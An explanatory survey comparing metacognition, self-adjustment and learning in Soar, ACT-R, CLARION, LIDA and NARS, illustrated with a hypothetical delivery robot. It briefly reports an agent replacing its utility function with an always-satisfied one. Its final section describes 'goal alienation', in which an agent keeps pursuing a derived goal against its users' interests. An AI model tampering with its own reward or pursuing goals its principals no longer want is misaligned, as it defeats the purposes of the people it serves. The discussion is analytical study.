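The "wall" that keeps an agent's rules from accessing its activation values is part of a wider division that Laird finds in both Soar and ACT-R, between agent data, metadata and status data. Agent data is the knowledge that rules work with. Metadata is information about that knowledge, such as activation, which the architecture uses for retrieval, decisions and learning. Status data describes what a module is doing, such as a failed memory search. Rules can read status data but not change it, and it is the agent's only direct source of information about its own processing.

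| Information in Soar | Can the agent's rules read it? | Can they change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, beliefs and plans in working memory | Yes | Yes |
| Status data, including the reason for an impasse | Yes | No |
| Stored facts and episodes | After retrieving them | They can store facts; the architecture records episodes |
| Activation and other metadata | No | Only indirectly |
| Production rules | No | Only by triggering chunking or reinforcement learning |
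| Decision procedure, chunking and update formulas | No | No |

The metadata includes the record of which rules and data produced each item in working memory. Chunking depends on this record, which is the most detailed execution trace that Soar keeps. The agent cannot consult it, but its programmers can, using commands that explain or draw the derivation of any chunk.

ACT-R gives its agents less information about their own processing than Soar does. Its status data does not cover rule selection, so an ACT-R agent receives no report when no rule applies, whereas a Soar agent receives a substate. Laird describes metacognition as relatively unexplored in ACT-R.

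Laird also asks whether rules need to be kept from accessing metadata. If rules could read an item's activation, an agent might use it to judge how far to trust a memory, though it would first have to know or learn what the number meant. Letting rules change activation would be riskier, because they would interfere with the processes that calculate it. Laird suggests that rules could perhaps be allowed to read metadata without changing it, as they already do with status data.

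### Chunks that slow the agent down

Soar compares every rule with working memory to find out which rules apply. A chunk saves reasoning steps but adds to this matching. Tambe and colleagues measured both effects on eight tasks. Chunking cut the number of actions in every task, by factors of about 5 to 14. In four tasks, total matching time fell to between a tenth and a fifth of its previous level. In the other four it rose, very slightly for a sliding-tile puzzle but fourfold for a magic square, where each action took about 25 times as long as before. Only these four tasks, among several dozen in the project's history, had this problem, so chunks that were slow to match were uncommon.

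A navigation task shows why matching a learned rule, or chunk, can take more computation than the original problem-solving. The agent moves on a grid where each point connects to four neighbours, and it finds a four-step route to its destination. It learns a rule that amounts to "if four connections lead from here to the destination, take the first of them." To check this rule, the matcher looks for every path of four connections from the current point, which generates 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches, compared with four for each step of the original problem-solving. The number grows exponentially with the length of the route, and no knowledge the agent acquires can guide the search or stop it early. Matching a chunk is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient general method is known.

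Tambe and colleagues solved the problem by restricting the language used to describe tasks to Soar so that each attribute can have only one value. A grid point, for example, has separate links for up, down, left and right instead of four interchangeable "connections". The agent then learns a rule for a particular route, such as up, right, up, right, which takes only four partial matches to check. On the magic square, chunking increased the time from 13.9 to 18.7 seconds with the original representation but reduced it from 12.6 to 2.7 seconds with the restricted one.

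The rules that required less matching were also less general. The agent would need 25 of them to cover every destination that the single harder-to-match rule covered, although all 25 together would require only 100 partial matches. On the sliding-tile puzzle, the agent learned 86 chunks, whereas it had previously needed 11.

Tambe and colleagues also considered having the system discard rules that were slow to match, but this conflicted with Soar's design. The agent could not judge which rules to discard because it had no access to them. A fixed procedure in the architecture could choose instead, but it would sometimes choose wrongly for lack of knowledge, and the agent could not overrule it. For example, a time limit on matching might block a rule that controls an important device at a critical moment. People therefore had to fix the problem by describing their tasks differently.

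Building a chunk also takes time, separately from matching it. Laird reports that this overhead is minimal in the current version and that the gains in performance far exceed it.

### Chunks that are too narrow or wrong

Chunks can also be too specific. Chunking in Soar 9.4 kept most of the exact values that happened to be in working memory. An agent doing subtraction learned one rule for taking 7 from 0 beside certain other digits, and needed another rule when the digits changed. According to *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, the Soar manual's chapter on chunking, this agent learned 1,263 rules in Soar 9.4 but eight in Soar 9.6. The newer method records the variables and constraints in each rule that fires, as well as the values that matched. One of the eight rules covers any column where the lower digit is larger than the upper one and the agent has to borrow across a zero.

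Programmers made this large improvement in how Soar learns by reimplementing part of the architecture. An agent running on Soar 9.4 could have accumulated narrow subtraction rules indefinitely without becoming able to learn broader ones by chunking.

A more serious fault arises when chunking leaves out a condition that mattered. The original method ignored the reasons for choosing one operator over another, on the assumption that preferences affect only how quickly an agent finds an answer, not its correctness. Suppose the delivery robot has an operator that declares a parcel undeliverable, and a programmer has marked it "worst" so that the robot uses it only after everything else has failed. In a substate, the robot tries every other option and then declares the parcel undeliverable. The resulting chunk may contain the facts about the parcel but not the requirement to try everything else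 first. If so, the robot will declare the next similar parcel undeliverable without trying the other options.

Soar's newer method can trace the preferences needed to select an operator and include the reasons for them in the chunk. This makes chunks more specific and, for agents like the robot, more accurate. Laird says the design ensures that rules are correct "relative to the reasoning in the substate". This guarantee is limited, because if the robot reasons from an outdated map, chunking will preserve the mistake.

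Chunking also requires the decisions in a substate to be deterministic, so Soar does not use it when numerical preferences decide the outcome. Laird's group has planned to allow chunking in these cases once the agent has enough experience that the resulting chunks are very probably correct.

### Proposals for more metacognition

The Common Model of Cognition, the abstract account based on Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, originally covered routine thinking but not metacognition. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) would have each module report to working memory on its current processing, use an episodic memory to let the agent recall its past reasoning, and let the agent represent imagined situations without confusing them with the real one.

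Soar already has a version of all three in its status data, episodic memory and substates. The main change would be more detailed status reports. A memory module could report a confidence level for an answer. It could also report that it has found only the answer's first letter, or that an answer probably exists although the search failed. Perception could report unexpected input.

In one of the proposal's examples, an agent plays Wordle, a game of guessing five-letter words. It retrieves "tripe", which its semantic memory flags as uncommon. Its episodic memory finds no game in which "tripe" was the answer but rates the word as very familiar. The agent infers that an uncommon word would be familiar only if it had already been an answer, so it discards "tripe". The agent's rules use these judgments about its memories, which at present they would have to make indirectly.

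The agent could reason only about what reaches working memory, so it still could not inspect the contents of long-term memory, including its own production rules. Laird and colleagues accept incomplete self-knowledge in exchange for efficient processing and a better fit with neural models of memory. They contrast their design with CLARION and MIDCA, in which separate modules monitor cognition and can access representations of the agent's procedural knowledge. The proposal also adds no new learning mechanism, so any lasting result of metacognition would come through the existing ones.

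In another example, a one-armed robot puts leftovers in a refrigerator, opening and closing the door for every item. When its instructor tells it to do better, the robot recalls the episode and notices that it keeps closing the door only to open it again. It imagines having just stored an item with others still on the counter, suppresses the action of closing the door, and learns to do the same in similar situations. The robot improves a skill by examining its own behaviour, but its learning mechanism stays the same. It could also learn rules about when to review its past work, and learned content of this kind can sometimes substitute for a new mechanism.

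In Soar, such a review would also be limited because episodic memory records only the top state. An agent can recall which operators it selected there, but not the substate deliberation that led to the choice.

The examples illustrate the proposal and are not experimental results. Laird and colleagues also do not specify much of the knowledge an agent would need to use the new information well. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) notes that researchers have not yet reached a consensus on adding metacognition to the Common Model.

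## Adjusting parameters and attention at run time: CLARION and LIDA

In CLARION, a separate subsystem can reset values such as the learning rate while the agent is running, whereas a Soar agent keeps its initial learning rate until its programmers change it. LIDA's designers intend its agents to learn what to pay attention to, including events in their own processing, without a supervising subsystem. Since a LIDA agent learns only from what it attends to, a change in its attention affects what it learns afterwards.

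### CLARION's four subsystems

*Modeling Meta-Cognition in a Cognitive Architecture* (Sun, Zhang and Mathews, 2005) divides CLARION into four subsystems. The action-centred subsystem chooses actions, which can be physical movements or internal steps such as starting an inference. The non-action-centred subsystem holds general knowledge and reasons with it. The motivational subsystem represents the agent's needs. The metacognitive subsystem monitors the others and can change how they operate.

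Each subsystem has an explicit top level of rules and symbols and an implicit bottom level of neural networks. Sun and colleagues use networks for the bottom level because they are hard to interpret, which matches people's poor access to their own implicit knowledge.

If the delivery robot ran on CLARION, both levels would propose an action at every junction. A network in the bottom level would estimate the value of each route and pick one at random, favoring those with higher estimates. The top level would find the rules that apply and pick one of their actions. The robot would then follow the top level with probability P and the bottom level with probability 1 − P. It could set P from each level's record of success. If the rules had succeeded three times as often as the network, for example, the robot would follow them three-quarters of the time.

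After acting, the robot updates both levels. It adjusts the network according to the reward, and it can turn a successful choice by the network into an explicit rule, such as "with a parcel for room 12, take the east corridor". The robot widens the rule's condition if the rule keeps working, perhaps to cover every parcel for that floor, and narrows it if the rule fails. Numerical thresholds determine when it makes either change.

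### What the metacognitive subsystem can set

Those thresholds are among the many settings that the metacognitive subsystem can change. The table gives the full list, with examples for the delivery robot.

| Setting | Example in the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Goals | Stop delivering and recharge |
| Reinforcement signals | Reward reaching the charger |
| Input filters | Ignore the time of day when choosing a route |
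| Output filters | Consider only movements, not speech |
| Learning method | Learn routes by reward or by extracting rules |
| Reasoning method | Reason from rules alone or also from similarity |
| Weighting of the two levels | Rely more on rules in an unfamiliar building |
| Learning rate and discount factor | Let each trip count for more |
| Temperature | Make choices less random |
| Thresholds for rules | Demand more successes before widening a rule |

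The subsystem gets its information from a monitoring buffer, which holds statistics on how well the other subsystems are performing and learning. The buffer also records how clearly one conclusion stands out from its rivals. If S is the strength of a conclusion, its relative strength is:

RSᵢ = Sᵢ / Σⱼ Sⱼ

Suppose the robot is working out who sent an unlabelled parcel. If three candidates have strengths of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the leading one has a relative strength of 0.6/1.5, or 0.4. If its only rival has a strength of 0.1, its relative strength is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. The robot has less reason to doubt this candidate in the second case, even though the evidence for it is no stronger.

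The metacognitive subsystem has two levels. Wilson, Helie and Sun say in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems* that the bottom level is usually in control, because people regulate their own thinking quickly and with little effort. Separate networks for goals, rewards, inputs, outputs and parameters therefore make most of the adjustments. Researchers can train these networks before a simulation begins, to represent instincts or earlier experience, so how well an agent adjusts itself may depend heavily on this training.

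All of this is runtime parameter adjustment, because the subsystem cannot write a new learning method. However, resetting the learning rate counts as a structural change in Koch's scheme.

Thórisson and Helgasson conclude that CLARION lacks meta-learning because the agent cannot reconfigure its structure. But they place it a step above Soar and NARS because it monitors its operation and changes its parameters at run time. Choosing a good learning rate would still count as meta-learning in the broader sense.

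### How temperature affects choice and learning

The temperature shows how much a single number can matter. CLARION's bottom level chooses actions by a formula usually called softmax, or a Boltzmann distribution:

P(a) = e^(Q(a)/τ) / Σ_b e^(Q(b)/τ)

Here Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, τ is the temperature, and the sum covers all the available actions b.

Suppose the robot values the east corridor at 1.0 and the loading bay at 0.5. With a temperature of 1, the two exponentials are about 2.72 and 1.65, so the robot chooses the corridor with probability 2.72/(2.72 + 1.65), or about 62 percent. A temperature of 0.1 raises the exponents to 10 and 5 and the exponentials to about 22,026 and 148, so the robot chooses the corridor about 99 percent of the time.

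The robot's estimates of the two routes are the same at both temperatures, but the temperature also affects what it learns next, because its network learns by correcting the value of the action it has just taken. The robot tries the loading bay on about 38 trips in 100 at the higher temperature, and on about one trip in 150 at the lower one. If someone clears the crates out of the loading bay and makes it the faster route, the robot with the lower temperature may take weeks to find out.

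At a high temperature, however, the robot takes the worse route on more than a third of its trips even while its estimates are right. A useful supervisor would lower the temperature as the estimates became reliable and raise it when the building changed. It would have to detect that change from the monitoring buffer, but a robot that almost never enters the loading bay collects little evidence about conditions there.

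### When one subsystem sets another's reward

Reinforcement learning needs a number that rates each outcome. Wilson and colleagues point out that the environment does not provide this number, since an action only leads to a new state. In CLARION, a module of the metacognitive subsystem produces the number by comparing the new state with the current goal, taking the active drives into account. The result can be a yes or no, or a measure of how far the state satisfies the goal.

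The goal in turn depends on the drives, which are the needs that the motivational subsystem represents. Wilson and colleagues give this example for hunger:

drive strength = 0.95 × max(0.30 × deficit, stimulus × deficit)

The deficit is how much the agent lacks something, and the stimulus is how strongly its surroundings offer a way to get it. The same formula could set the strength of the robot's drive to recharge. When the battery is half empty (deficit 0.5) and no charger is in sight (stimulus 0), the drive's strength is about 0.14. Beside a charger (stimulus 0.8), it rises to 0.38, so the robot is more inclined to recharge when it can.

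The metacognitive subsystem scores each goal by multiplying the strength of each drive by how well the goal has served that drive in the past, then adding up the results. It chooses the goal with the highest total. The current goal gets a bonus so that the agent does not keep switching. Suppose the robot also has a drive to deliver parcels, with a strength of 0.30, and that each goal serves only its own drive. If we ignore the bonus, the robot keeps delivering when no charger is in sight and stops to recharge when it passes one.

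Once the goal changes, the agent earns a reward for reaching the charger that it would not have earned a minute earlier, so the action-centred subsystem is now learning by a different standard. Whether CLARION has changed its own evaluation criterion depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the whole agent, it has changed a criterion that one of its parts uses, but if it is only the action-centred subsystem, an outside process has changed its criterion.

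Even with the wider boundary, the change is local. The drive formulas, the procedure for scoring goals and the mechanism that turns goals into rewards all stay the same. The reward depends on the state, the goal and the drives according to the same fixed rule before and after the robot decides to recharge.

Wilson and colleagues describe the primary drives as more or less hard-wired. These include physical needs, such as food and safety, and social ones, such as recognition, fairness and curiosity. An agent can also acquire derived drives through conditioning or instructions, and the robot's drive to deliver parcels would be one of these. A new derived drive can change what the agent pursues, which comes closer to a change of criterion. But the agent acquires such drives while satisfying the primary ones, which it cannot rewrite.

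Fixed drives give some protection against the shortcut in Everitt and colleagues' analysis, where a chess-playing agent replaced its utility function with one that was always satisfied. If the metacognitive subsystem began to reward the robot for standing still, the battery would keep draining and the drive to recharge would grow, giving the subsystem a reason to set a different goal. This works only if the agent measures its deficits accurately, because a faulty battery gauge would distort the drive, the goal and the reward.

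### Simulations of human metacognition

CLARION's developers have tested the metacognitive subsystem mainly by reproducing results from psychology. In an experiment that Janet Metcalfe published in 1986, 134 students read a story containing a puzzle. Every ten seconds they rated how close they felt to the answer, from 0 for "cold" to 10 for certain. Of these students, 43 gave the right answer and 44 gave a wrong one.

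Surprisingly, the students who were right had felt colder. The difference was statistically significant for the final rating (F(1, 68) = 15.00) and for the last two ratings together (F(1, 50) = 6.48), but not for the last three (p = 0.09). Metcalfe suggested that some students had thought of several plausible answers. These students felt less certain of each answer, but having to compare them made them more likely to pick the right one. Students who thought of only one answer felt confident in it, often wrongly.

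Sun and colleagues built this explanation into CLARION. They gave some simulated students many rules, and others only a few, for linking events in the story to possible answers. The metacognitive subsystem selected the relevant inputs and a reasoning method, then monitored the conclusions. An answer's relative strength served as its warmth rating, and the simulated student reported the answer once that strength passed 0.5.

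The simulated students who were right gave an average final rating of 3.3, and those who were wrong gave 5.2. Their ratings just before the final one averaged 3.3 and 5.1. The difference in final ratings was highly significant (F(1, 298) = 92.8), partly because the simulation compared about 300 ratings, while the original experiment compared about 70.

The simulation matches the direction of the human result. Sun and colleagues report significance tests for the students but not their average ratings, so we can't tell whether the simulated gap of about two points is the right size. They also chose how many rules each simulated student had, in line with Metcalfe's explanation. The result shows that this explanation could account for the pattern, but others might too.

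Another simulation required the supervisor to intervene. Dedre Gentner and Allan Collins studied how people draw conclusions from not knowing something. When one person was asked whether they had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon, they said no, because "it's not something that one would forget". People similarly deny that Henry Kissinger is six foot six because they think they would have heard about it.

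In Wilson and colleagues' account of the simulation, the agent begins with ordinary inference. If the monitoring buffer shows that every conclusion is weak, the metacognitive subsystem changes the goal to "lack-of-knowledge inference". The agent then checks how much it knows about the subject. If many of its rules could have led to the conclusion but none has made it stronger than 0.1, the agent answers no. If it has no such rules, it gives no answer, because its failure to reach the conclusion is then not evidence against it.

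The agent behaved as the researchers predicted. The human evidence consists of remarks people made while answering, and the researchers report no numerical measure of fit. But the supervisor did more here than in the Metcalfe simulation, because it detected a failure and redirected the reasoning.

A model of an experiment on stereotyping continuously adjusted how often its agent answered by explicit rules rather than by its network, while the rules themselves stayed fixed. In the experiment, people saw a black or white face and then had to identify an object as a gun or a tool, and some expected their answers to become public. In the model, anxiety and the expectation of an audience strengthened a drive for honour, and the strength of this drive determined how often the agent used the rules. Rule use followed an inverted U, peaking when the drive was moderately strong.

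These three simulations cover goals, filters, reasoning methods and the balance between levels, but none of them tests whether an agent learns better when its supervisor changes the learning rate or the temperature during operation. They are therefore better evidence that CLARION can imitate human self-monitoring than that self-adjustment makes an agent more capable.

Sun and colleagues argue that ACT-R would have difficulty reproducing the Metcalfe result because its rules could not access the relative strengths that the model calculates. Modellers also often make metacognitive adjustments to ACT-R by changing its parameters by hand. This agrees with Laird's account, in which rules cannot access metadata.

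Sun and colleagues also consider the objection that an architecture explains more if metacognition arises from its ordinary mechanisms rather than from a special module. They reply that a constrained architecture explains little if it cannot reproduce most of the phenomena. The 2025 proposal to extend the Common Model of Cognition weakens this reply. Its confidence reports would let ordinary rules make at least some of CLARION's judgments without a separate supervisor.

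### LIDA's cognitive cycle

LIDA grew out of IDA, a program that found new postings for US Navy sailors. Many small programs called codelets do much of LIDA's processing. Each watches for one kind of situation and acts when it finds it. No central module directs them. *Mind According to LIDA*, a tutorial on the architecture, describes the processing as almost entirely local, with a single nearly global step.

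That step is part of a three-phase cycle. In the understanding phase, detectors pick out features of the incoming data and activate memories of objects, events and relations. Codelets combine these with recalled episodes into a model of the current situation. If the delivery robot ran on LIDA, its model might include a locked door, a low battery and a person calling its name.

In the attending phase, attention codelets select the parts of this model that are relevant to them and form them into coalitions, which are groups of related information. One codelet might group the locked door with the parcel that has to go through it, while another selects the low battery. The coalitions compete in the global workspace, and the most salient one wins, for example because it is urgent, threatening or unexpected. LIDA then broadcasts the winning coalition's contents to the rest of the system. The developers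 call these contents conscious, meaning only that other processes can use them, and take no position on whether the system has experiences.

In the action phase, the broadcast activates schemes in procedural memory. A scheme pairs an action with a suitable context and an expected result. LIDA selects one action and carries it out. The developers estimate that a cycle takes 200 to 300 milliseconds in people. Cycles overlap, so five to ten can begin every second, but broadcasts are at least about 100 milliseconds apart.

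The broadcast also triggers several kinds of learning at once. If the robot attends to the locked door:

- perceptual learning can add a category for locked doors, or strengthen an existing one
- episodic learning records that the door was locked on this occasion
- procedural learning updates the scheme "push the door, and it opens"
- attentional learning updates the codelets that look for obstacles

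LIDA adds new items readily and lets them fade if later broadcasts do not reinforce them. In the conceptual design, stronger feelings increase learning up to a point and interfere with it beyond that. This gives LIDA something like a learning rate that varies during operation with the content of each broadcast, and no supervisor sets it.

Feelings are also the standard for what is worth learning. LIDA has no built-in drives, but each feeling is permanently positive or negative and varies only in intensity. CLARION and LIDA therefore both give an agent fixed standards for judging its experience.

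### Learning what to attend to in itself

Thórisson and Helgasson note that LIDA handles internal data in the same way as data from the environment. Its detectors can respond to internal conditions, and its actions can be internal, such as writing a proposal into the workspace. The workspace also briefly keeps a record of the most recent broadcasts. An attention codelet can in principle respond to any of this as it would to an object in the environment.

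Suppose the robot keeps wavering between two routes. One codelet proposes the corridor, another objects that it is crowded, a third proposes the loading bay, and a fourth objects that it is slow. Each idea in turn wins the competition for the workspace. A codelet that detects repetition could enter this pattern in the competition. If the pattern won, LIDA would broadcast that the robot was wavering, and a scheme could respond by choosing either route. The same broadcast could strengthen the codelet, so that the robot detected its indecision sooner next time.

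The developers propose three remedies for this problem. A proposal could lose strength each time it reaches the workspace. A "timekeeper" codelet could allow less time whenever the deliberation restarts. Or a metacognitive process could monitor the deliberation and choose an option if it goes on too long. Only the third requires the system to represent its own indecision.

Attentional learning can amount to meta-learning even though the rules of learning stay the same. Every kind of learning in LIDA depends on the broadcast, so a robot that learns to attend to the right things will learn better routes, categories and schemes. But attentional learning can also make other learning worse. A codelet that wins often gets reinforced, which helps it win again, and a robot that attends too much to its battery might miss a change in the building. Decay and the extra salience of unexpected events partly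 counteract this.

CLARION and LIDA can make similar adjustments in different ways. In CLARION, one subsystem sets the input filter, whereas filtering in LIDA emerges from competition among codelets that each handle a narrow task. This makes it easier in CLARION to identify which part made an adjustment. An adjustment in LIDA can start anywhere, but it must win the competition for the workspace before the system can learn from it.

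### Why the cycle stays the same

Attentional learning changes which coalition wins, but coalitions still compete, one still wins, and learning still follows the broadcast. LIDA learns by writing to its memories and codelets, which don't contain the code that runs the competition. The robot could learn to notice that its deliberations take too long, but not to broadcast two coalitions at once. Thórisson and Helgasson conclude that LIDA is well suited to introspection and self-improvement at the level of content, while its architecture remains fixed.

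The boundary would be less clear if an agent could create new attention codelets. Codelets are programs, so an agent that wrote one would be adding a component that influences its own learning. This would count as structural self-modification if one treats codelets as part of the architecture, but not if one treats them as content. Goertzel raised this difficulty of drawing a line between architecture and content.

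LIDA's developers defend the fixed cycle. In *Meta Learning, Change of Internal Workings, and LIDA*, McCall and Franklin (2012) accept that monitoring and regulating one's own learning is essential, at least for people, but they see no evidence that an agent also needs to change its architecture. They argue that an agent that did so while running might disable itself, much as a change in the workings of a brain can cause epilepsy. They suggest that the best form of meta-learning for the foreseeable future is for human researchers to keep designing and testing architectures.

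Thórisson and Helgasson agree that random changes would probably be catastrophic. But they reply that a system could simulate and evaluate a planned change before making it, and that a generally intelligent system would be too complex for people to build by hand. McCall and Franklin also asked for a demonstration that an agent had improved its performance by changing its own workings in real time, and Thórisson and Helgasson referred them to forthcoming results from AERA.

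### What LIDA's developers have built and tested

LIDA's conceptual model is much larger than its software framework. By 2014 the framework, written in Java, included most of the memories and the basic cycle, but most of the learning mechanisms had been described without being implemented. IDA had a version of procedural learning, and perceptual learning was under development for a simulated infant monkey that learns alarm calls. The developers still listed learning new attention codelets as future work.

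The developers tested the framework with four agents that reproduce human experiments. One agent presses a button when a light turns green. Its cycle took 283 milliseconds on average over 30 runs. The developers' benchmark for adult reaction times was about 200 milliseconds. They attributed the difference mainly to people's ability to anticipate the signal, which the agent lacked.

Another agent reproduced an experiment in which a line jumps rapidly between twelve positions on a screen. People adjust the speed until they see twelve motionless lines. The original experimenter took the results as evidence against the idea that perception consists of separate moments, but LIDA's broadcasts are separate events and the agent still produced the same results. The remaining two agents modelled attention, including the attentional blink, in which people miss an item that appears shortly after another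 one they were looking for.

These experiments tested the timing of the cycle and the competition for attention. None required an agent to improve its attention through experience or to detect a problem in its own reasoning. The developers also wanted a single set of internal parameters that would fit many experiments. That goal is appropriate for a theory of the human mind, but it is almost the opposite of CLARION's approach, in which a subsystem changes the parameters to suit the task.

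Later work filled some of the gaps. Kugele and Franklin (2020), in *"Conscious" Multi-Modal Perceptual Learning for Grounded Simulation-Based Cognition*, implemented perceptual learning by combining LIDA with neural networks that learn to compress and regenerate their inputs. CCRG's *Papers*, the publication list of the Memphis group behind LIDA, includes a 2012 computational model of attentional learning, a 2015 model of movement learning with a variable learning rate, and a broader 2021 paper on learning in LIDA.

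The list ends in 2023 with two papers on agents that describe their conscious contents to others. Such reports are a form of self-inspection, not self-adjustment, so the evidence that LIDA can adjust itself still comes more from its design than from experiments with complete agents.

### How LIDA divides its computing resources

Attention is important in a robot largely because the robot cannot process everything in time. Thórisson and Helgasson object that LIDA does not adjust its processing to the resources available, since every cycle selects one coalition however busy the system is. But they add that LIDA can learn to filter its data better, which indirectly improves its use of resources.

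McCall and Franklin give four counter-examples. A shortage of time can make a situation more urgent, and so more likely to win the competition for the workspace. A timekeeper can end a long deliberation. The resources available in a situation help determine which schemes become active. In the model of the attentional blink, demanding items can temporarily use up a limited supply of attention.

These examples show that limits on time and attention can influence what LIDA does, but not how the system should divide processor time and memory among its codelets when it has too little for all of them. The third example seems to concern the agent's circumstances more than its computing power. McCall and Franklin also explain that the software measures time in "ticks", which can be arbitrarily short on a powerful enough computer. This makes simulated timing easy to control but does not help a robot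 whose computer is too slow.

The framework has a task manager that runs codelets in parallel, but in 2014 the developers said their agents were not yet advanced enough to test how much parallel operation mattered. In a crowded corridor, the robot might have hundreds of codelets ready to run and time for only fifty before it had to brake. Salience determines which coalition wins the workspace, but a codelet must run before it can propose a coalition. The design would need another rule for which codelets to run first, and LIDA could learn to improve that rule only if its designers let the broadcast change it.

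## Composing new procedures by reasoning: NARS

Wang designed NARS for times when its computer is too slow, a case for which LIDA would need an extra rule. The design rests on the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources, which *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) breaks into three requirements. The system must run on a fixed amount of processing power and storage. It must handle problems that can arrive at any moment and whose solutions may lose value with delay. It must also accept any content that its language can express, even if its designers did not expect it.

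These requirements explain most of the design. NARS treats every belief about the world as open to revision, because new evidence may contradict it. It chooses which beliefs to consider, because it cannot consider them all, and it forgets the least important ones when its storage fills up.

### Beliefs as records of evidence

NARS stores its knowledge in a formal language called Narsese. A simple statement might be that a robin is a type of bird, and an "if-then" statement can link two simpler ones. Some statements describe operations, which are events the system can bring about by running code. *DriftScript* (2026), which introduces an easier notation for programming these systems, gives the example of a Narsese sentence meaning that pressing the switch while the light is on turns the light off. The sentence states a fact about the switch and also works as a very short program for turning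 off the light.

Each belief has a truth value made up of two numbers, frequency (f) and confidence (c):

f = w⁺ / w

c = w / (w + k)

Here w⁺ is the amount of evidence for the statement and w is the total amount of evidence. The constant k, which is 1 by default, sets how quickly confidence grows.

Suppose the delivery robot runs on NARS and has an operation for pushing a door. The door opens on three of the first four attempts, so the belief "if I push the door, it opens" has a frequency of 3/4, or 0.75, and a confidence of 4/5, or 0.8. The next day the door opens on all six attempts, and that evidence alone gives a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 6/7, or about 0.86. A revision rule pools the two sets of evidence into nine successes in ten attempts, which gives a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91.

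The more confident the robot is in a belief, the less a surprise changes it. If the door sticks on the next attempt, the frequency falls from 0.9 to 9/11, or about 0.82. If the robot had started with 90 successes in 100 attempts, the same failure would have lowered it only to 0.89. Confidence never reaches 1, so evidence can overturn even a belief the designers installed. The revision rule applies only when the two sets of evidence are separate. If they overlap, NARS chooses one of the two beliefs to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

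These formulas depart from ordinary probability theory. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) compares them with PLN, a probabilistic logic, and notes that one NARS formula copies the frequency of a conclusion from a single premise, which no Bayesian method would do. A Bayesian method would need to know how common each category is, but NARS does not use that information. PLN and NARS often give similar results when this information is very uncertain.

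### Choosing what to process next

NARS works on tasks, which can be new information to absorb, questions to answer or goals to achieve. In each cycle, it selects a concept, then a task and a belief connected with that concept. It applies whichever inference rules fit the pair, stores the results and adjusts the priorities of the items it used.

Each selection is random, but items with higher priority are more likely to be chosen. *Behavioral Self-Programming by Reasoning* (Wang, 2011) lists the factors that determine an item's priority, including its quality (lasting merits such as simplicity and confidence), how useful it has been, and how relevant it is to recent events. Thórisson and Helgasson call a task's priority its urgency and explain that it decays over time at a rate set by a second value, durability.

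Suppose a trolley blocks the corridor, and the task of getting past it has a priority of 0.8 but a low durability, so its priority halves every hundred cycles. The robot is also looking for a better route to room 12, a task with a priority of 0.5 that loses only a tenth in that time. If the chance of working on a task is proportional to its priority, the robot first spends about 62 percent of its steps on the trolley. After a hundred cycles the priorities are 0.4 and 0.45, and the robot spends about 47 percent of its steps on the trolley. If something else blocks the way, the new information raises the priority of that problem again.

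The robot has reallocated its time without changing the rules of the lottery, which makes this runtime parameter adjustment. The allocation also responds to workload, since a task gets less time when more tasks compete with it. Thórisson and Helgasson identify a weakness in how urgency and durability are assigned. NARS sets these values for the goals it derives, but people set them for the goals they give it. If several people give the robot errands without consulting one another, they could easily set incompatible values.

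Because the lottery depends on recent experience, the robot may solve the same problem differently on different days. In *Case-by-Case Problem Solving*, Wang accepts this loss of predictability in exchange for flexibility.

### From a first success to a reusable procedure

The robot has separate operations for calling the lift, entering it and pressing the button for the third floor. Nobody has told it that together they lead to the third floor. One day it performs all three in order and arrives there. NARS can combine events that follow one another into a compound event, and its induction rule then produces a new belief:

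(call lift, enter lift, press 3) ⇒ on third floor

A conclusion from one observation has at most one unit of evidence, so its confidence cannot exceed 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. The revision rule pools the evidence from each later trip. After nine successes in ten trips, the belief has the same truth value as the one about the door, with a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of about 0.91. If the procedure fails only during fire drills, the robot can also learn a version that includes this condition.

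When the robot has to deliver something to the third floor, NARS reasons backwards. Being on the third floor is a goal, and the belief says that the compound operation leads there, so performing that operation becomes a candidate goal. Each goal has a desire-value, which has the same two parts as a truth value and measures how far an event would lead to what the system wants. Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, proposes calculating the desire-value of a derived goal with the formula that NARS uses for deduction:

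f = f₁f₂

c = f₁f₂c₁c₂

If the goal of reaching the third floor has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, the goal of using the lift gets a frequency of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and a confidence of 0.9 × 1 × 0.91 × 0.9, or about 0.74.

The robot does not act on this immediately. Its other goals may count against using the lift, for example if it has learned that its trolley jams the doors. NARS combines the reasons for and against into one desire-value, then applies a decision rule based on how desirable and how feasible the operation is before carrying it out.

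The robot can now use the three-part operation as a single step in a longer one, such as "collect the parcel, take the lift to the third floor, drive to room 12". According to Wang's course notes, *Problem Solving and Decision Making*, the system can execute compound operations "without much reasoning", so it doesn't have to plan the lift journey again. NARS can also combine operations in parallel, make them conditional or repeat them.

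Wang calls this self-programming. It belongs to the first of the three levels that Thórisson and colleagues distinguish, because the robot only combines operations it already has. Wang adds that this kind of self-programming does not require a system to modify its own source code, which is often not the most reliable, feasible or efficient approach.

Unlike a rule in Soar, a procedure in NARS is a belief like any other. The robot can answer questions about it, use it as a premise and weaken it when it fails. But learning is slower than with chunking, because it takes several successes to raise a procedure's confidence. In Koch's scheme, both kinds of learning are local changes.

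### Goals that outlast their purpose

All of NARS's original goals come from its designers and users, but the goals it derives from them can persist after they stop serving the original ones. Suppose the robot concludes that a cluttered lift lobby delays deliveries and adopts the goal of keeping the lobby clear. If the office later moves its post room and the robot no longer needs the lift, it may still keep clearing the lobby, even when this makes its deliveries late.

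Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* calls this goal alienation. NARS processes a derived goal independently of its parent and does not permanently maintain the link between them. The book gives several reasons. Remembering every link and checking it each time would take too many resources. A derived goal may also serve other goals, or become useful again later. Even at the start, the system cannot be sure that a derived goal serves its parent, because the belief connecting them may be false.

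In Soar, subgoals disappear along with the substate that held them. Thórisson and colleagues therefore classify derived goals in Soar as logically dependent on the original goals, whereas those in NARS and Ikon Flux may become independent.

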